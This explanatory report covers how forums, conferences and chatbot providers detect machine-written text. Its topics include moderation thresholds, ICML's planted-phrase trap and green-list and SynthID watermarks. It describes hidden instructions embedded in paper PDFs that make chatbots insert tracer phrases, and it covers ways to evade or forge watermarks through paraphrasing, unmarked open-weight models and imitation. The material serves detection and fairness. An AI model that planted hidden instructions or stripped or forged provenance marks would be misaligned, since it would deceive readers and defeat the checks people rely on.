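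Some smaller sites use software to make the first decision on a post. LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI, automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detection system. LessWrong used to apply its rules mostly to newcomers but now treats established members similarly. The moderators don't give the threshold in their announcement, but they say they are lowering it. According to a comment there, the factors they consider include Pangram, an AI detector, and whether a post "smells" like AI.

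The forum allows AI text in labelled blocks. An author who used a model heavily but stands behind every sentence can message the moderators before publication to ask permission to omit the label. The announcement gives the same contact for questions and bug reports, but describes no separate appeal process for people who say they used no AI.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda tested the rule with four of his own posts, which he said he had written with substantial help from a model. All four scored zero on the forum's detector, and the moderators said the posts were fine. The screening therefore catches text that still reads like a model's, but the written policy covers more than that.

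A LessWrong user complains in *A letter to the Editor* that the forum values long, structured, well-formed arguments, but the people who naturally write this way are the most likely to be flagged. The user thinks this reverses the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. The forum could test the complaint by publishing how many of its pre-2020 posts would fail at the current threshold.

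The EA Forum (2026), a site for people interested in effective altruism, labels posts instead of blocking them. Since July 2026 it has run the AI-text detector Pangram on each post and sorted the scores into four bands, from no label to "~Entirely AI Written". It set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text would get no label. Authors can see the result while the post is a draft, and can dispute it by emailing the moderators or reporting their own post.

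The moderators had already used Pangram internally and call it "remarkably accurate", but they give no error rates. They introduced the labels because asking authors to disclose AI use hadn't worked. Some people who had used AI only for research added unnecessary notices, while others posted barely edited machine text and claimed to have revised it substantially.

### Removing a post, banning a person, naming a person

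A school can ask a student for drafts and talk to them for an hour, but a moderator often knows only a username, and the person behind it can have a chatbot answer any questions. Moderators also have far more to check. In early 2023 Stack Overflow received an estimated 700 AI answers a week. If an expert needed 20 minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 230 hours of unpaid work a week.

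These limits reduce the harm a mistake can do, which can justify acting on weak evidence. Suppose that wrongly removing a good answer does half as much harm as leaving a machine-written one up. By the rule used for Washington State's detector flags, a moderator should remove the answer if the probability of machine authorship is above 33%. A wrongful ban does much more harm, so the 91% threshold from that example would suit bans better.

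A confident moderator's flag, which has a likelihood ratio of 15 in the 2024 report, could often justify removing a post but not banning the user. If one in ten user-reported posts is machine-written, this flag raises the probability that a reported post is machine-written from 10% to about 63%.

Prolific writers need particular protection from bans because, like the student with 40 essays, they have many chances to be wrongly flagged. Stack Overflow's earlier policy of suspending people on a first offence therefore put its most active contributors at the greatest risk of being wrongly suspended. Starting with a warning reduces that risk.

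A removal is mild only if it can be reversed. Moderators need to keep the deleted text, tell the author why they removed it, and have a second person review appeals. Even then, a volunteer who spent an evening on an answer may not return to appeal.

Publicly naming a person is harder to undo than removing a post, because other people can copy the accusation. Every reader can see a label on the EA Forum, whereas a rejected LessWrong post never appears. The label is easier to defend because the EA Forum permits AI writing, so being labeled doesn't mean the author broke a rule. On Substack, a newsletter platform, readers can now scan posts with Pangram, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). Any reader can therefore publish a score as an accusation without the platform checking it first.

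### Judging the fault and ignoring the author

Moderators could avoid most of these problems by leaving authorship undecided and removing a post because it is false, cites an invented source, ignores the question or advertises something. The author could then respond by producing the source or showing that the code works, and a careful second-language writer would not be penalized for a style that resembles a chatbot's. Stack Exchange proposed this approach in 2023, when it told moderators to act against large amounts of bad content without mentioning AI.

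This approach works best for faults that anyone can check quickly. It works badly for answers that look right but are subtly wrong, which were the reason Stack Overflow banned AI text. Votes don't reliably expose these answers, because readers who miss the mistake may vote for them. The EA Forum's moderators describe a similar problem with posts that look well argued but contain only a few bullet points' worth of ideas. Readers have to spend time on each post before they can tell how little it contains.

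Judging quality also misses text that is accurate but misrepresents what its author believes. LessWrong's moderators argue that readers want to know what the writer believes and why. If a chatbot's wording makes an author sound more confident of a claim than they are, the post misleads readers even if the claim is true.

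## Watermarks and planted phrases as proof of machine origin

Moderators who judge a post by its style look for features that machine text happens to have, so someone has to measure how often human writing has them too. An organiser who plants a mark before anyone starts writing can set the false-positive rate in advance. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, did this in 2026 to catch reviewers who had used a chatbot against the rules.

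### Two phrases for each paper

ICML reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use one to understand a paper or polish a review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper, which allows about 14 billion different pairs. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF for chatbots to include both phrases in the review. A chatbot would read this instruction, but a person normally wouldn't see it. A reviewer who uploaded the file and pasted the chatbot's answer into the review form would therefore unknowingly submit both phrases.

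The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. A person checked every one, since a reviewer who had noticed the hidden text might quote the phrases to report them. The conference deleted all of these reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases.

ICML requires every submission to nominate someone to review other people's work. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role. In the harshest penalty, the conference rejected all 497 papers that had nominated them, about 2% of all submissions.

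Eight days after announcing the penalties, the organisers added that the chance of having wrongly flagged even one Policy A review was 0.0001. This figure covers all those reviews together, which makes it far stricter than an ordinary false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags one text in 1,000 would produce about ten false accusations for every 10,000 honest reviews.

The organisers also had little trouble showing that machine origin amounted to misconduct, the step at which many accusations against students fail. Policy A banned all use of language models, so they didn't have to determine whether the chatbot had supplied the ideas or only the wording. They said they were not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews.

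The 0.0001 covers only coincidence, not the chance that the organisers mixed up two reviewers' names or that the person checking the flags misread a comment about the hidden text. For DNA from one or two people, PCAST considered laboratory mistakes a much bigger risk than chance matches, and the same is probably true here.

The figure of 795 also can't be used to estimate how many reviewers broke the rule. Agarwal and colleagues say that the method is easy to get around and was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. In their tests, most chatbots followed the instruction over 80% of the time. The true number of violations was therefore probably higher.

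### Why a reviewer's style doesn't matter

Rao, Kumar and colleagues introduced the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025). In one version, they instruct the chatbot to begin the review with an invented citation, such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)". They drew each review's citation at random from 109,989 possible combinations of 9,999 surnames and 11 years.

A person can begin a review with at most one of these citations. The organisers' draw has nothing to do with what that person writes, so the chance that the two agree is at most 1 in 109,989. This holds even for someone who begins every review with a citation. If the phrase can appear anywhere in the text, a human-written review that happens to contain k phrases from a list of W has a chance of

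false flag = k / W

The formula doesn't depend on vocabulary, grammar or first language. So a reviewer whose prose sounds exactly like a chatbot's is no more likely than anyone else to be falsely flagged, and the same people aren't repeatedly flagged by mistake, as they may be with a detector.

The list must be long and its phrases rare. Rao and colleagues also tried a list of 1,000 unusual technical terms, but the average review from a 2021 conference already contained more than four of them. A term drawn at random from the list appeared in about 0.4% of those reviews, which would mean about 40 false flags in 10,000 reviews.

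A conference also has to allow for the number of reviews it checks. The usual correction divides the acceptable risk of a false flag equally among them. To keep the total risk at 1% over 28,028 reviews, the risk for each review could be only 1 in 2.8 million. A list of 109,989 citations is too short to get the risk that low, so the organisers could never flag anyone under this correction.

In a better method from Rao and colleagues, the organisers count how often any citation on the list appears in any review before they look up which citation was drawn for which paper. In 28,028 reviews from 2024, there were about 700 such appearances. Each had a 1 in 109,989 chance of being the citation drawn for that paper, so the expected number of false flags was 700/109,989, or about 0.006, and the chance of even one false flag can't be higher than that. If the count is too high, the organisers set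 aside some reviews or citations until the total risk is acceptable.

This test produced no false flags in the 2021 and 2024 reviews. The researchers had also mixed in 100 machine-written reviews containing the planted citation, and the test caught all of them at a total risk of 1%.

### Objections to the trap

A punishment can be unfair even when the flag is accurate. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that a reviewer's breach can lead to the rejection of every submission that lists that person as an author. Co-authors who never saw the review could therefore have a paper rejected after a year of work. The rule gives research groups a reason to choose careful reviewers, but a doctoral student can hardly supervise how a senior colleague writes a review.

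Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a digest of a report in *Nature*, quotes a critic who expects the penalties to "demotivate all the reviewers". He thinks reviewers will avoid any option that bans AI. If he is right, conferences that let reviewers choose may run short of people willing to work without a chatbot.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used hidden prompts later the same year. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found one after converting a paper to a Word document. He rejected the paper, assuming the authors had planted the prompt to get a favourable review from a chatbot, but withdrew the rejection after finding a prompt in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake and never corrected it, although the organisers told those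 who asked not to penalise the authors.

Auer also argues that designing a trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replies that researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews.

The Transmitter gives "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper" as examples of planted phrases from NeurIPS, and a person could easily write the second. Sara Atito, an AI researcher, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own. If the phrases were also the same each time, the calculation for ICML would not apply, because it relies on a separate random draw for each paper. The error rate would depend on how often reviewers use those words. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss the details.

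Teachers can hide a phrase in an assignment in the same way, and they should be at least as careful. A student who uses a screen reader may hear the hidden instruction and follow it, thinking it is part of the task. The student would then be wrongly flagged, and no list of phrases, however long, could prevent that.

### How a green-list watermark works

A planted phrase works only when the accuser supplies the document that goes into the chatbot. A watermark requires the chatbot's provider to cooperate instead. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hide a pattern in the model's choice of tokens:

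1. The model calculates a score for every token that could come next.
2. The software turns the previous token into a number and uses it to start a random-number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
4. The software adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens.
5. The model picks the next token in the usual way, but green ones are now more likely.

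The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green token when several would do equally well, but it makes little difference when one token is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack".

Anyone who knows the splitting rule can rebuild the lists for a finished text and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A person who doesn't know the rule should choose green tokens only about as often as chance predicts. If T is the number of tokens, γ the share of the vocabulary that is green and G the number of green tokens in the text, then

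z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the expected count. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and 130 of the tokens are green. The expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. If scores for human-written texts follow a normal distribution, about one in 90,000 of those texts would score that high.

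In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test at this length, marked texts contained an average of 159.5 green tokens. The researchers flagged texts scoring above z = 4, where the theoretical false-positive rate is 3 in 100,000, and caught 98.4% of the marked ones. These rates give a likelihood ratio of about 33,000, compared with 90 for the invented detector in the Washington State example. At a base rate of 5%, a flag would be correct more than 99.9% of the time.

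These figures depend on assumptions that may not hold for real writing. The bell curve is an approximation, and *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that it understates the false-positive rate for texts of exactly this length. An exact calculation for 130 green tokens gives about 1 in 75,000. The difference would hardly matter to a misconduct panel.

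Repetition matters more, because if "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the pair appears. A 200-token text that uses the pair 30 times has 115 green tokens and a z-score of 2.1 even if only half of its other 170 tokens are green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair only once. In large experiments, *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that earlier methods "largely underestimate the false positives" at strict thresholds, and proposed tests with more accurate false-positive rates.

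The rate of 1 in 90,000 is also an average over all the ways the vocabulary could have been split. If a company uses the same secret key for years, its lists stay the same, so a person whose favourite expressions happen to be green could repeatedly score somewhat high. ICML's reviewers didn't face this risk, because each paper had its own planted phrases.

### Google's SynthID-Text

The best-known watermark in wide use is SynthID-Text, which Google applies to answers from its chatbot Gemini. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how the watermark chooses each token through a small knockout tournament.

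The software first combines the last four tokens with a secret key and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a series of random scores, each 0 or 1. The model then draws candidates according to its usual probabilities. A three-round tournament uses eight candidates, and some may be the same token. They compete in pairs, with the first score deciding the first round, the second score the next, and so on. Ties are broken at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

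A detector with the key recalculates the scores of the tokens in a text. The scores should average about one half in human writing and slightly more in watermarked text. Because each candidate token is drawn from the model's own probabilities, the model still picks each token as often as it would without the watermark, averaged over the random scores. The green-list bonus, by contrast, changes those probabilities and can make the writing worse.

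Google tested whether watermarking affected users' ratings of Gemini's answers by sending some questions to a watermarked version of the model and others to an unwatermarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which could easily be chance. Google then added the watermark to Gemini's regular answers.

The trial is good evidence that a company can watermark text on a huge scale without annoying its users. It didn't measure how often the detector flags human writing. Dathathri and colleagues tested detection separately, on smaller public models, with the false-positive rate set at 1%. A university that used that setting on every essay would get as many false flags as it would with the hypothetical detector.

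*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one of SynthID's two detection methods is trained on examples and has no controlled false-positive rate. Its estimate of the probability that a text carries the watermark depends on those examples, so an accuser who relied on it would face the same calibration questions as with an ordinary detector. The researchers work for Meta and were promoting their own watermark, but the criticism is sound.

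The TextSeal watermark shows what a better check looks like. In its developers' tests on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the detector's false-positive rate never exceeded the rate they had calculated. It could also find a marked passage of 400 tokens inside a human-written document of 12,000. The software corrects for the number of places it searches. The person who accused Freddie deBoer over one section of his essay made no such correction. Outside researchers would still need to repeat the test on student essays.

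### A test against courtroom standards

Tamim and Khan asked whether watermark evidence would hold up in an American court. They tested a green-list watermark, a variant called Unigram that uses the same green list throughout, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. The middle column of the table covers only paraphrases of texts in which the detector had originally found the watermark.

| Watermark | Marked texts missed | Marks lost after paraphrase | False flags on paraphrased human text |
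|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 21 of 30 (70%) | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 (83%) | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text | 24 of 30 (80%) | 58 of 59 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

The 24 SynthID texts in the first column all got an "uncertain" result, so the detector had not classified them as human-written. One of its false flags was a sentence people use for typing practice. With a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5.4%, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only about 4.

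All three watermarks met the Daubert factors on testing and peer review. None had a stable error rate or recognised standards for forensic use, and Tamim and Khan judged that the relevant experts only partly accepted them.

The miss rates are high in large part because the texts were only 50 tokens long. With half the vocabulary green, a text of 200 tokens needs 129 green tokens, or about 65%, to pass z = 4. A text of 50 tokens needs 40, or 80%. That is roughly the average for marked text in the 2023 study, so even a well-marked text of that length would often fail.

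The test was also small, with 30 marked texts per method and fairly small models, and it can't show how Google's own version of SynthID performs. The two green-list methods falsely flagged none of 237 texts. By the rule for studies that record no errors, their true false-flag rate could still be over 1%, so the test can't confirm a theoretical rate of 1 in 90,000.

WaterPark, a much larger evaluation described in *Watermark under Fire* (2024), had a very different result on untouched text, where Tamim and Khan quote its detection rate for SynthID as 0.998. The two studies agree much better on rewritten text. In WaterPark, SynthID's rate fell to 0.498 after moderate paraphrasing, and a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought every method below 30%. The green-list method caught 86% of rewritten texts from one model and 33% from another.

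A watermark can be very reliable for long text copied unchanged. No single sensitivity figure applies to the texts people actually submit, because sensitivity depends on how much they rewrote and which model they used.

### A missing mark clears nobody

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all machine-written essays come from chatbots that add a watermark, and that 60% of those watermarks are still detectable when the student submits the essay. A detector would then find a watermark in 30% of machine-written essays. If it also wrongly flags 3 of every 100,000 human-written essays, a detected watermark has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If 5% of submitted essays are machine-written, detecting a watermark raises the probability of machine authorship from 5% to 99.8%.

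If the detector finds no watermark, the probability that the essay is machine-generated falls only from 5% to about 3.6%. The student may have written the essay, used a chatbot that adds no watermark, or rewritten the chatbot's output. A panel that accepted a clean result as proof of innocence would clear many students who had cheated.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this worse. Both watermarks described above work when the model picks a token. People who run a model on their own computer control that step, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to make them add a mark. Those most determined to hide their use of AI will prefer such models, so watermarks may mostly catch careless people, as at ICML.

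A detected mark is also weak evidence of how the student used the chatbot. If Gemini only translated the student's own essay, the English text will probably still carry Gemini's mark.

Light proofreading should produce a much weaker watermark than rewriting does. When a chatbot copies out a student's sentences and corrects the commas, nearly every token is already decided, which leaves little room for a watermark. This would be an advantage over the detectors that flagged lightly polished writing, but none of these studies tested whether proofreading has this effect.

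### Forged marks and secret keys

A watermark can be present and still mislead. Someone can learn to imitate a company's watermark and add it to other text. Sander and colleagues also found that a model trained on another model's watermarked text can produce text with a detectable trace of the same mark, which may then point to the wrong company. That error matters less in a student's case than in a dispute between companies, since a machine would still have written the text. Forgery matters more, because someone could add the mark to text that a person wrote.

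Few people would go to such trouble over a first-year essay. It is more plausible in a political dispute or when someone wants to ruin an author. In those cases, an investigator should ask how the text reached the accuser and compare it with the copy the author kept.

Whoever holds a watermark's detection key decides who can check the evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe two options. If the company that runs the model publishes its watermarking rule, an accused student can repeat the test, but people can also study the rule to avoid or copy the watermark. If the company keeps the rule secret and runs the test itself, the student has to trust a result that nobody else can reproduce. An independent laboratory could hold the key, test the detector on human writing and examine disputed texts for both sides.

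A company might give each user a separate watermark key to find out which account produced a text. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that false detections rise with the number of keys the software checks. If each key has a 1 in 90,000 chance of a false match, an essay written by a person would match the keys of about 11 in a million users. The company would need a far stricter threshold, and an accuser should always say how many keys they tried.

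### Searching a provider's records

A company could also keep a record of everything its chatbot writes and search those records for a disputed text. A match would be easier to understand than a watermark, because a panel could put the essay next to the chatbot's answer, as it does with a copied source.

Dathathri and colleagues note that this approach needs coordination between companies and raises privacy concerns, since someone has to store and search everyone's conversations. Dartmouth's search of one person's Claude logs raised the same privacy concern on a much smaller scale.

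The direction of copying can also be unclear. A student might paste a finished essay into a chatbot and ask for comments, and the chatbot might quote half of it in reply. A search of the chatbot's answers would then find the student's own sentences. The investigator needs the whole conversation, with timestamps, to see who wrote them first.

A company could limit the intrusion with safeguards like those suggested for university chatbot logs, such as accepting only texts from formal cases and returning only the matching passage and its context. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of innocence, as is a missing watermark.

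### What the law requires for text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers text. Its duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission published the code in June 2026 to help companies comply. The code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

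The article treats AI providers and the people who publish AI output differently. Providers must mark what their systems generate so that software can recognise it. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* says the code recommends machine-readable marks for text where technically feasible. The law exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change the user's input. It sets no maximum false-positive rate.

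Publishers' duty to add visible labels is narrower. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) describes it as covering content on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. A student essay on photosynthesis would not need a label, and neither would most novels. Leaving out a label in these cases may still break a university's or publisher's own rules.

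Tamim and Khan cite California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, as another law that requires watermarks, and quote its demand for a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". But the act's disclosure rules cover only images, video and audio, so they don't help a teacher determine whether an essay was machine-generated.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require services to add a visible notice to generated text and to put information about its origin in the metadata of files. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Metadata belongs to the file, so it is usually lost when someone copies a paragraph into another document. Users can also ask for text without the visible notice, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

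### Should chatbots have to watermark their text?

The best argument for watermarks is that they can make accusations fairer. A detector learns what human writing usually looks like, so it may wrongly flag people who write differently. A well-designed watermark depends mainly on a secret random choice and doesn't rely on machines writing differently from people. Its error rate therefore doesn't need to be higher for second-language writers, and it can remain useful as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues also found that SynthID worked consistently across languages, whereas a detector does badly in languages it wasn't trained on.

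Supporters can also point out that a safeguard doesn't have to catch everyone. ICML's method was public and easy to avoid, but it still found 795 reviews. Many people who misuse a chatbot are in a hurry and paste its answer unchanged. A legal duty also has an advantage over voluntary marking, because a company that chooses to add a watermark may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The case for watermarks is weaker if governments expect them to separate human writing from machine writing in general. They would miss machine-generated text that is paraphrased, short or produced by an unmarked model. A student who openly used Gemini to translate an essay could look guiltier than one who secretly generated the whole text with an unmarked model.

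Requiring the large chatbot companies to watermark their output seems worthwhile, provided the law also requires independent tests of their detectors on human writing. The accused should have access to the same detector as the accuser. Schools would still have to check drafts and talk to students, because most of the machine-written essays they receive might carry no watermark.
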